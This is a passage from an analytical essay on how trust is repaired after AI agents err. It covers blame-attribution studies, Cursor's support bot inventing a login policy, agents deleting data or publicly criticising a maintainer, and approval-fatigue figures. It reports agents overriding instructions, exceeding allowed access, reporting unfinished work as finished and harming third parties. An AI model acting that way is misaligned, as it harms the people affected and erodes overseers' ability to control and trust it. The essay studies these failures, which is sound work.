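None of Caponetto's strategies fits this case. The e-mail made no promise that Sage could withdraw, and correcting a factual error would not have addressed the offence. Caponetto doubts that a speaker can take back a greeting, because once you have acknowledged someone, there is nothing left to cancel. Much the same seems true of thanking a stranger. The usual compensating action, a follow-up message, would have repeated the offence, particularly if an agent had written it. When the contact itself is the harm, an operator may do best to apologise once, in public or through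 a person, and then leave the recipient alone.

The damage was still fairly small. Pike lost some time and got angry, and much of his anger was about the AI industry in general. Willison later called the attack on Shambaugh "significantly worse", because AI Village had not tried to force anyone to accept its agents' work.

### When a prompt correction is enough

Most wrong messages cause much less trouble. Suppose an agent tells four clients that Thursday's call is at two o'clock, then writes again ten minutes later to say it's at three. The clients change their calendars, and a week later most of them will have forgotten the mistake. The correction works because it reaches the same four people through the same channel, completely replaces the old time, and arrives before anyone has turned down another appointment.

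The source of the error corrects it quickly, as the research on misinformation recommends. A meeting time also isn't information about anyone's character, so it leaves no bad impression that could outlast the correction.

Changing any of these details can change the result. If one client booked a flight during the ten minutes, the agent's operator has a small version of Air Canada's problem. If the first message said the call had to move because another client was being difficult, and that client received it too, sending the new time corrects the calendar, but the client has still read the insult. If the agent gets the time wrong every week, the clients will keep changing their calendars, but they will also start phoning the office to check.

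## Who loses trust when an agent errs

Clients who phone the office to check an agent's meeting times have stopped trusting something, but it could be the agent, the person it works for or the company that sold it. The damage from an agent's error can fall on any of five bearers:

- the agent itself, meaning the particular assistant that acted
- the principal it acted for
- the deploying company, which built the agent and offers it to users
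- the model's maker, which trained the language model inside the agent
- AI systems in general

One organisation can fill several of these roles. OpenAI was the principal, the deploying company and the model's maker when its experimental agent entered the Australian statistics site. The roles were separate in the PocketOS deletion, where the agent worked for PocketOS, Cursor supplied it and Anthropic had trained the model.

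### One insulting e-mail

Suppose Maria, an architect, lets an assistant answer routine e-mail from her account. Tom, a builder, asks for the second time when her drawings will be ready, and the assistant replies that he would know if he could read. Tom reads the reply. Ten minutes later Maria notices it and presses "undo", which removes it from both mailboxes and marks Tom's question as unanswered.

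The company that deployed the assistant may lose little trust, because it told Maria she could take back anything the assistant sent, and she could. But Tom saw an insult arrive under Maria's name and then disappear. He doesn't know she has an assistant, so he thinks she was rude to him and then tried to hide it.

If Maria explains that software wrote the message, Tom may think better of her manners but worse of her judgement, because she let it write to him in her name. He may also become suspicious of the next supplier whose e-mails sound machine-written. And he has only her word that the software was to blame, and someone who had been rude could give the same excuse.

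| Who bears the damage | Whose trust is at stake | What the undo does | What might repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant | Maria's | Little, since it could insult someone else tomorrow | Better conduct, or fewer permissions |
| Maria | Tom's | Nothing, and it may make her look evasive | An apology and explanation from her |
| The deploying company | Maria's | Shows that its safeguard works | Requiring her approval before replies go out |
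| The model's maker | The deploying company's | Nothing | A better model, with test results |
| AI systems in general | Tom's, and that of anyone he tells | Nothing | Long experience of agents that behave well |

### How people divide the blame

Whether the explanation helps Maria probably depends on how much the assistant decided for itself. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American adults a story in which an AI system hacked bank accounts and people lost money. In one version, the user told the AI to make money by hacking. In another, the user only asked it to make money, and it chose the method. In a third, it also chose the goal, having worked out that money would bring it influence. About 160 people each read one version and rated the user's and the AI's blame on separate scales from 0 to 100.

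| Who decided what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the method | 87 | 47 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the method | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both | 49 | 73 |

Participants blamed the user much less when the AI had chosen the method, but it made no further difference if the AI had also chosen the goal. By analogy, Tom should blame Maria less for asking for a reply than for asking for an insult. He might still blame her a fair amount, since participants rated users' blame at about 50 for an innocent request in the story.

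Later experiments in the series added more parties. One included a developer that had skipped its security tests. Participants thought the developer was a major cause of the loss, and their ratings of the user fell, even though the user in this version had also left the system unsupervised. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the method, the tool scored 79 for blame and the model 70, while the user's score dropped from 50 to 28.

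The user made the same request in both versions, so a principal may be able to escape some blame just by describing the software in more detail. The scores for the tool and the model are also weak evidence of how people might divide blame between a deploying company and the maker of the model it uses, because participants rated the software and not the businesses behind it.

People may blame an AI agent less than an employee who did the same thing. In a study by Carro and Lagnado, a human who decided to hack banks after an AI asked for money scored 94 for blame, while an AI that made the same decision after a human asked scored 74. Other evidence suggests that people treat the two equally. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies with 628 participants, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine both acted autonomously.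 In the first two studies, participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, whether human or machine.

Even if Tom decides that the insult was mostly the assistant's fault, he still has to go to Maria or the company to get something done about it.

### Judging every AI by the conduct of one

Tom's suspicion of other suppliers' e-mails has some experimental support. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants on government uses of AI, such as allocating benefits and law enforcement. When people learned that an AI system had failed, they generalised the failure to other AI systems more broadly than they generalised a person's failure to other people. Longoni and colleagues call this algorithmic transference, and think it happens because people see AI systems as more alike than human beings are.

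Those studies concerned errors, whereas *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) examined deliberate wrongdoing. In its first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human, whose department had a deadline. In the neutral version, the assistant installed software by the standard procedure. In the other, it deliberately downloaded malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind, and many of its colleagues got into trouble. Participants then rated how likely the assistant, and assistants of the same kind, were to act immorally, for example by doing something illegal.

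The second experiment, with 684 people, used the same story but gave the assistant a name, Ezal. Participants rated Ezal, AIs in general and humans in general. The average ratings of each group, from 1 to 7, were as follows.

| Group | After the neutral act | After the sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants, when a chatbot acted | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants, when a human acted | 2.67 | 3.49 |
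| AIs in general, when an AI acted | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general, when a human acted | 4.05 | 4.15 |

When Ezal was an AI, the sabotage raised participants' ratings of Ezal by 2.8 points and of AIs in general by 1.1. They judged a human Ezal just as severely but didn't change their view of humanity.

The "double standard" of the title is a difference in how far opinions moved. Even after the sabotage, participants thought AIs in general less likely to act immorally than humans in general. The comparison is also uneven, because people have met thousands of humans, and one more saboteur shouldn't much change their opinion of humans in general. The first experiment compared chatbot assistants with human assistants, and the gap between them was small enough to arise by chance about 7% of the time. Manoli and colleagues took their ratings straight after the story, so they can't show whether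 the suspicion lasts or whether people act on it.

Some of this generalising is reasonable. Two assistants from different companies may run on the same model, and an insult from one is then evidence about the other, more so than with two human secretaries who had the same training. The insult is much weaker evidence about an assistant built on another maker's model, and hardly any about a program that predicts floods. A user who doesn't know which products share a model can't easily make these distinctions, and may find it safer to distrust them all.

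The spread of distrust also weakens the incentive to prevent errors. If Tom stops answering automated messages from anyone, companies that had nothing to do with the insult lose some of his attention. The company that sold Maria her assistant doesn't bear that loss, so it has less reason to prevent such errors than their total harm would justify. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality.

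### The login policy that Cursor did not have

In April 2025, a year before the PocketOS deletion, Cursor's maker, Anysphere, was harmed by a false answer from its own AI support bot. Programmers were being logged out of Cursor when they moved between devices. When one of them wrote to customer support, the bot replied under the name "Sam" that this was expected behaviour under a new login policy, which did not exist. According to eWeek, the reply said that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription".

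Programmers often work on several machines, so the invented rule gave them a good reason to leave. In *A customer support AI went rogue*, Goldman (2025) describes reports of users cancelling their subscriptions as the news spread through programmers' forums. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* also links the false policy to cancellations, but it is unclear how many people left.

A cofounder, Michael Truell, replied on Reddit: "We have no such policy." He blamed an incorrect response from the support bot and apologised for the confusion. In a statement on the forum Hacker News, quoted in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, he apologised again and said that the company now labelled AI replies to support e-mails and had refunded the developer who raised the issue. The company also fixed the bug that caused the logouts by creating unwanted sessions on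 slow connections. eWeek reported refunds to affected users, but Truell's statement mentions only the one developer.

Anysphere was both the bot's principal and the company that deployed it, and unlike Air Canada it didn't try to separate itself from its chatbot. The first failure it had to repair was the invented policy, which was most likely a failure of skill and which Truell could correct in a sentence. The second was that people had decided to let the bot sign itself "Sam", and customers who had thought they were writing to a person could reasonably see that as dishonest. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, made this complaint in a post that Goldman quotes, adding that AI can't take responsibility for its mistakes, "so it falls on you". The labels dealt with the second failure for future customers.

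Goldman never names the company that made the model behind Sam, so her readers seem to have overlooked it, but she does draw their attention to AI systems in general. She moves from Cursor to Air Canada's chatbot, then to complaints about a chatbot at the payments company Klarna, and finally to the risks of autonomous agents. One executive she interviewed, Amr Awadallah of Vectara, called the incident "exactly the worst-case scenario" slowing the adoption of agents, although Sam only answered e-mails.

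The company recovered. That April, it had reportedly been in talks to raise money at a valuation of nearly $10 billion. According to Nolan (2025), in *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*, it was worth $29 billion by December, and Truell told a conference that AI handled 80% of its employees' own support tickets. Growth on that scale can hide the permanent loss of many customers.

### Replacing or retraining the agent

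Anysphere could also have replaced Sam, a repair with no close human equivalent. An employer can dismiss a rude secretary or send them on a course, but can't change the secretary's temperament overnight. A company can come close to that with an agent by retraining the model on further examples or swapping it for another, while the agent keeps its name, its files and its access to Maria's mailbox.

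The case for replacement is that it can remove the disposition that caused the failure, whereas an apology only promises to control it. It also protects people who never complained. And the company can test whether it worked by running the old and new models on the saved conversation with Tom. If the old model insults him in 12 of 300 runs and the new one in none, the change has probably helped. Even then, 300 clean runs can only show, with 95% confidence, that the new model's rate of insults in that conversation is below about 1%. (The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.)

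Users may respond well to news of a replacement. Sen and Lee wrote that an AI system which visibly improved ended up more trusted than at the start, citing *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024). They describe the repair as a behavioural update that showed real improvement, but in the experiment the update was a message.

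Pareek and colleagues asked 300 people to judge whether an AI had correctly identified pictures. Half saw animals and half saw geometric shapes. Some pictures were familiar, such as a cat or a circle, so participants could tell when the AI was wrong. Others were obscure animals or shapes the researchers had invented. The AI was right 80% of the time in the first ten trials, 20% in the next ten and 80% in the last ten. Before the last ten, one group saw no message, while the others saw an apology, a denial, a promise to do better or an announcement that the model had been updated. A six-second pause made the update look more convincing, but the AI was simulated, so there was no model to update.

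On a scale from 1 to 7, trust fell from 3.94 to 3.20 in the shape task and from 4.42 to 3.72 in the animal task while the AI performed poorly. The AI then improved equally for everyone. Without a message, trust recovered only in part. With the announcement, it finished about 0.7 points higher than without a message in both tasks, and above the average from the first ten trials. The promise did no better than no message, and the denial did worst. Trust finished 0.4 to 0.5 points higher with the announcement than with the apology, but this difference was not reliable.

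The comparison between messages is better supported than the claim about the starting level, because only 30 people in each task saw the announcement, and the starting level was an average over all five groups. But if trust ended higher than it began, it was too high, because the AI was no more accurate in the last ten trials than in the first ten, and participants had since seen it do very badly. Some said they assumed an updated model would be more accurate, and one was less suspicious that the AI was giving wrong answers on purpose.

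Real improvement alone did not fully restore trust, but improvement with a fictional explanation did. Pareek and colleagues did not test an AI that announced an update and kept making mistakes, so the study can't show how long an empty announcement would work. The result still gives companies a reason to announce updates whether or not they have fixed anything, and users a reason to ask for the test results.

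### What replacement removes

A new model also lacks the old one's track record. Suppose Maria's assistant has filed 2,000 invoices with one mistake. Its error rate is then below about 0.24%, with 95% confidence. If a replacement files its first 100 invoices perfectly, the same confidence level only puts its error rate below about 3%. It would have to file about 1,260 invoices without a mistake to bring that limit down to 0.24%. Retraining the assistant to be polite may have made it worse at filing, and Maria would have trouble telling for months.

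The company can shorten the wait by running the new model on the 2,000 old invoices, since it already knows the right answers. This works less well for e-mail, because nobody can test how Tom would have reacted to a reply that the old assistant never sent.

Replacement can also make it harder to hold anyone accountable. If the company deletes the old model, no one can rerun it to find out why it insulted Tom or whether it would have insulted others. The company may also be tempted to respond to complaints by blaming a previous version, even though it sold that version too. Shambaugh wanted GitHub to keep the matplotlib agent's account for a similar reason.

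The reply is that the agent was never really accountable, because it couldn't compensate Tom and punishing it would have taught nobody anything. People can still hold the company accountable after it replaces the agent, provided it keeps the old model and the logs and accepts responsibility for every version it has sold under the same name. On this view, the objection is to destroying evidence, which a company can avoid when it replaces an agent.

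The reply is less convincing about relationships. In Sen and Lee's experiment, when Dr. Kerry corrected the chatbot Drew, participants trusted Dr. Kerry more than Drew (5.29 against 4.79 out of 7). But people who had confided more in Drew changed their minds more when Drew made the correction, and this link was absent when Dr. Kerry made it. The evidence is indirect, because Dr. Kerry was a newcomer and an expert, not Drew's replacement. It suggests that users may trust a new agent quite readily, but that their history with the old one may not make the new one more persuasive, particularly if its manner is different.

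Some failures come from the system around the model rather than the model itself. With Replit's shared database, even a better-behaved model could have deleted live data with one wrong command. Maria's company might do more good by making the assistant show her each reply before sending it, which would protect her from the new model's mistakes as well as the old one's.

Neither remedy helps restore Tom's trust in Maria. He has never used the assistant and won't see the announcement of its update, so she still has to call him.

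## Judging social reversibility before an agent acts

Maria wouldn't have to phone Tom if her assistant had waited fifteen minutes before sending the insulting e-mail, because she noticed the insult after ten. But if she held and read every e-mail the assistant wrote, she might as well write them herself. She needs a way to tell beforehand which actions could cause social damage that is hard to undo. AI companies and researchers have published several ways of sorting agents' actions by risk, but most of them assess effects on files better than effects on people.

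### How current guidance sorts actions

OpenAI's 2023 paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* offered an initial set of practices for keeping agents safe and accountable, and listed questions to settle before anyone codified them. Later guidance is more specific, and the paper is now mainly of historical interest.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers, includes a sample instruction written for the model Claude Opus 4.6. It encourages the model to take local, reversible actions such as editing files, but to ask the user before three kinds of operation:

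- destructive ones, such as deleting files or database tables
- ones that are hard to reverse, such as overwriting a project's shared history
- ones that other people can see, such as sending messages or commenting on someone's code

The instruction lists visibility as a separate entry, so it covers a message that the agent could delete a second later. But it treats all visible operations alike, so the agent would have to ask before correcting a typo in a public comment, just as it would before accusing a colleague of incompetence. None of the examples covers reading private files.

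Another sample in the same guide, for agents that handle payments or customer records, deals more with what people will believe. Claude must not send a message in someone's name unless that person has approved it or it is labeled as written by an assistant. Under this rule, either Maria would have read the insult first or Tom would have known that software wrote it. Anthropic warns that the sample guides Claude but doesn't enforce anything.

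Claude Code also has an "auto mode", in which an automated check replaces most requests for approval. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, it blocks anything irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The last condition covers many messages to strangers, but not a colleague opening a shared document, because the colleague is inside the environment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading files is on a built-in list of safe actions because it can't modify state. This makes sense for a programming tool, which reads files constantly, but the same rule could let an agent open a folder of medical records.

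*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026) gives a broader account of effects on people. It describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and the company uses it in training. When Claude weighs a possible harm, it should consider how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether they consented. Psychological and financial harms count, including harms to third parties. Claude should also raise concerns before a task rather than abandon it halfway. But the document leaves Claude to judge how this applies to a particular e-mail, and its warnings about unrecoverable situations are mainly about catastrophes.

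OpenAI's equivalent, the October 2025 version of its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), lists sharing inaccurate and damaging information about a person, which social media may amplify, as a possible error. It recommends controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI similarly expects agents to fill in missing details while carefully controlling real-world side effects. OpenAI therefore considers other people's reputations, but "side effects" is a broad term that covers both a deleted folder and a damaged reputation.

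The most detailed scheme comes from research on phones. In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) began with five headings: the user's intent, effects on the interface, effects on the user, reversibility and frequency. Twelve specialists then revised the scheme in four workshops, which added a heading for effects on other people, partly because people who receive sensitive information can't "unsee" it. The final version has 10 general categories and 35 specific ones.

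It divides reversibility into five types. Some actions are reversible only for a limited time, such as a message that the sender can retract within two minutes. Others become harder to reverse as a process advances, as when a customer cancels an order after it has shipped. Another type covers actions that leave a trace after they are undone, such as an editing history or a confirmation e-mail. The type called "social perception changes" covers actions that affect how others judge the user.

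These categories come close to describing social irreversibility, but the scheme doesn't link them. Someone using it can record that a message is retractable and that it changes what people think of the sender, but not whether retracting it would restore their earlier opinion. The examples of what remains after an undo are all traces in software. Because "social perception" concerns only the user, a false accusation against someone else has no obvious place in the scheme.

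Zhang and colleagues then asked trained annotators to apply the scheme to recorded phone tasks, with two people judging each one. The pairs agreed about reversibility only 55.5% of the time, but they agreed on the overall level of impact 95% of the time. The impact level depended on whether they would let software do the task alone, want to confirm it first or insist on doing it themselves. Most of the tasks were harmless, such as searching, which makes agreement easy. Still, people seem to have a better sense of which actions they want to control than of which they could undo.

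### Five questions to ask first

An agent, or the person setting its permissions, could supplement these schemes with five questions based on evidence about how people respond to errors and repairs.

1. Who can observe the act? Anyone who may read the log later counts, and a post in a group chat usually does more than the same message sent privately.
2. Would an error look like a failure of skill or of honesty? Making good the loss repairs trust less reliably after a failure of honesty. The agent has to judge this from what the recipient will know, which in Tom's case did not include the assistant.
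3. Could anyone rely on it before it is reversed? Moffatt bought a plane ticket on the day the chatbot gave its wrong answer. The risk is high when recipients are likely to act sooner than the principal is likely to notice the error.
4. Does it concern someone who never agreed to deal with the agent? Lemkin chose to use Replit, could restrict what the agent did and could stop paying for it. Shambaugh and Pike had no such control. The experiments say little about this, so the case for asking rests mainly on fairness, and on the difficulty of repairing a relationship that never existed.
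5. Will the reversal itself be visible? If so, the agent's operator should be ready to explain it, since an unexplained deletion invites guesses.

If somebody will observe the act, one bad answer may be enough reason to wait, so the answers aren't scores to add up. For example, a false accusation against a stranger is dangerous even if nobody spends money because of it. The other questions hardly matter for social reversibility if nobody will ever observe the act.

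An agent could also answer the questions badly. The five language models that Zhang and colleagues tested tended to overestimate the impact of actions and missed some finer distinctions, though giving them the scheme improved their judgements of overall impact. Those models are now two years old, and newer ones may do better. But an agent that doesn't notice a sentence is insulting won't predict that it will offend, so the principal should decide some of the answers in advance.

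### Ten actions and their repairs

The table applies the questions to ten common actions. The type of violation is only a likely first reading.

| Action | Technical undo | What persists | Likely violation | Best-supported repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting shared work, then restoring it | Restore a saved version | Time colleagues spent searching or redoing it | Skill | Exact restoration and a short account of the cause |
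| Reading private files without need | None, since nothing changed | Reluctance to confide in the organisation | Integrity | Telling the people concerned and removing the access |
| Sending a wrong detail, then recalling the message | Recall or delete it | The false belief, and curiosity about the deletion | Skill | A prompt correction from the same account |
| Granting access to the wrong person, then revoking it | Revoke the permission | Whatever that person read or copied | Skill | Changing exposed passwords and telling the data's owner |
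| Inviting someone, then uninviting them | Cancel the calendar entry | Embarrassment, and other plans they turned down | Skill, but it may look like a deliberate slight | Reasons given by a person, and payment of any costs |
| Rejecting an applicant by mistake | Change their status | A poor opinion of the firm, or a job accepted elsewhere | Skill | A quick, explained correction and a fresh review |
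| Publishing criticism of a named person | Delete the post | Copies, and a bad impression that outlasts the belief | Integrity, if it is false or vindictive | A public withdrawal that gives the true account |
| Making an offer without authority | Withdraw it | Purchases and plans based on it | Skill, or integrity if the firm disowns it | Honouring the offer or paying the difference |
| Overriding an explicit instruction | Roll back the changes | Doubt about whether the agent will obey next time | Integrity | Full admission, and a technical block on doing it again |
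| Reporting unfinished work as finished | Correct the report | Doubt about earlier reports | Integrity | Admission before discovery, and results the user can check |

The evidence for the last column is uneven. The repayment experiments provide good support for exact restoration after a failure of skill, and research on misinformation provides good support for explained corrections. In Moffatt's case, the tribunal ordered payment of the difference. The entries for private files, access and invitations are inferences from other situations, because the experiments described earlier didn't test them.

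Mistakenly rejecting a job applicant is easy to underrate because a recruiter can change "rejected" back to "under review" with one click. But if the agent sends the rejection at nine and the applicant accepts another job at noon, a correction at two can't help much. The applicant also never chose to have software make the decision.

### Five choices in a small firm's inbox

Suppose an agent manages the inbox of a workshop that restores furniture. A customer, Helen, has written twice and posted a review to say that her table came back scratched. The owner, Ruth, is out until three. The agent is considering five actions, ranked below from 1 (easiest to reverse) to 5 (hardest).

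| Action | Technical undo | Technical rank | Social rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply under the review that the scratch was already there | Edit or delete at any time | 1 | 5 |
| Move another customer's appointment to make room for Helen | Move it back | 2 | 3 |
| E-mail Helen a promise of free repair | Cancel within 30 seconds | 3 | 4 |
| Send Helen a £60 refund by bank transfer | Only if she sends it back | 4 | 2 |
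| Permanently delete the second copy of her complaint | None | 5 | 1 |

The public reply is the easiest action to undo technically, but it does worst on the five questions. Anyone choosing a restorer can read it. It accuses Helen of lying, and if Helen is right, it makes Ruth look like a liar. A reader may book another workshop that afternoon. Helen agreed to deal with Ruth, not with an agent. She may also still have a screenshot of the reply after it is deleted.

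The promise of free repair is less damaging, but Helen may rely on it and stop looking for someone else to fix the table. If Ruth withdraws it, she breaks a promise the agent made in her name. Omar, the customer with the appointment, gets an automatic notice when the agent moves it and another when the agent moves it back. If both arrive within a few minutes, he will probably just be puzzled. If he has already swapped a shift at work, the move is less socially reversible than the promise.

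A mistaken refund costs the workshop £60 but probably won't offend Helen unless Ruth asks for it back. Nobody is likely to notice or care about the duplicate complaint.

An action needs care if it ranks as hard to reverse either technically or socially. A sixty-pound refund is still a payment, so under Anthropic's sample instruction for payments, Claude would prepare it and leave a person to release it. The second complaint might include a photograph missing from the first, so the agent should archive that complaint, which does no harm.

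A sensible agent would archive the duplicate, draft the offer of repair for Ruth, and leave the review and Omar's appointment alone. It could also send Helen a two-line message, marked as coming from the workshop's automated assistant, saying that Ruth will see her complaint this afternoon. Helen can't unread that message either, but it commits Ruth to very little.

### Drafts, delays and private messages

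A draft is the safest of the usual precautions, because nobody outside the firm sees it until a person sends it. But it takes Ruth time and makes Helen wait. If Helen hears nothing until the evening, she may conclude that the workshop is ignoring her, and a perfect reply won't entirely change that. Waiting therefore has social effects too, and Askell and Carlsmith similarly don't want Claude to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe.

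Delaying messages takes less attention than approving each one, but a delay helps only if somebody checks the messages during it. Suppose Ruth checks the outgoing mail at random moments, once an hour on average. The chance that she checks at least once during a delay of t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/60), which is under 1% for 30 seconds, 22% for 15 minutes, 63% for an hour and 98% for four hours. Few customers would accept a four-hour wait for every reply, so long delays are best kept for complaints and commitments. A second program could check all outgoing mail within seconds, but it might miss the same problems as the first.

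Sending criticism privately before publishing it limits how many people see a mistake. The matplotlib agent could have sent its complaint privately to the maintainers, who would have explained their policy. But people can ignore private criticism, and a warning about a dangerous product may come too late if the agent waits for a reply. Privacy doesn't help when the contact itself is unwelcome, as it was for Pike.

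By asking first, the agent can get facts it lacks. Ruth may remember the scratch, or have a photograph of the table as it left the workshop. She can also decide in advance how the agent should handle whole types of message, so that it confirms appointments by itself but never replies to a review. Asking works less well when the agent does it often, because people who get many requests stop reading them carefully.

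### How carefully people approve

Anthropic calls this approval fatigue. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of individual permission requests. This is weak evidence of fatigue by itself, because most requests were probably safe, but the company also ran an experiment.

In one study, 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor knew they were taking part in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the tester received a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

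The testers had none of their own code at risk in the test environment, so people protecting their own business might be more careful. Anthropic was also using the results to justify a change to its product. An insult is also easier to recognise than a dangerous command. The figures therefore may not transfer to messages. Even so, Anthropic announced in October that it would make automated checking the default in most of its Claude apps, not only the coding tool.

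Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but people may also read them more carefully because they describe a purpose as well as a step. Ruth would probably make a better decision if the agent asked once how she wanted to handle Helen's complaint than if it asked her to approve each of five actions.

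Ruth might also catch more of the harmful errors if the agent asked her to approve fewer messages. Suppose it sends 200 messages a week, ten of which could do lasting harm, and one of those ten is wrong. If she has to approve all 200 and catches 5% of the harmful errors, she stops one about every 20 weeks. If she approves only the ten and catches 17%, she stops one about every six weeks.

Both results are poor, so Ruth shouldn't rely on approval alone. If an agent must never make payments, Anthropic suggests giving it a tool that only queues them, and no tool that can move money. Ruth could similarly let the agent draft replies to reviews but give it no way to post them, a limit that works even when she is too tired to read carefully.

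### Why the test need not stop useful work

One objection is that almost every message is socially irreversible, because undoing it can't make the reader forget it. An agent that took the five questions seriously would therefore ask about everything, which wouldn't save anyone work. Askell and Carlsmith themselves count checking in more than necessary on simple tasks as a fault.

But social irreversibility is a matter of degree, so the agent need only ask when the likely damage outweighs the effort of checking. Let p be the chance that a message contains a harmful error, k the chance that Ruth catches the error if she reads the draft, L the time it would take to repair the damage, and r the time it takes to read the draft. Reading saves time on average when

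p × k × L > r.

Suppose 2% of the agent's messages contain an error, and Ruth takes 20 seconds to read a draft and catches half of the errors. If an error in an appointment takes two minutes to fix, reading the draft takes 20 seconds and saves 1.2 seconds on average, so she should let the agent send it unread. If an error in a reply to a complaint takes five hours to fix, reading saves three minutes on average, so she should read it. Reading breaks even when an error takes about 33 minutes to fix, or about 98 minutes if Ruth catches only 17% of errors, as the testers did early in a session.

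These figures are invented, and minutes are a crude measure of lost trust. Ruth should also count the time and distress of Helen, Omar and anyone else affected, or she will approve messages that cause little trouble for her but a lot for them. But even a rough estimate is enough to distinguish appointment confirmations from accusations, and confirmations are far more common in most inboxes.

Data from Zhang and colleagues also suggest that people don't want to supervise everything. The researchers asked participants to record phone actions that would make users uncomfortable if an AI agent did them alone. Annotators still judged that the agent could safely do 26.8% of these without confirmation. They wanted to confirm another 49.3% and do only the remaining 23.9% themselves.

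Some people already divide their work this way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses auto mode for all his coding to avoid constantly clicking "approve". He makes an exception for work that involves other teams. When Claude Code reviews a colleague's proposed code on his behalf, he turns manual approval back on and checks each review himself.
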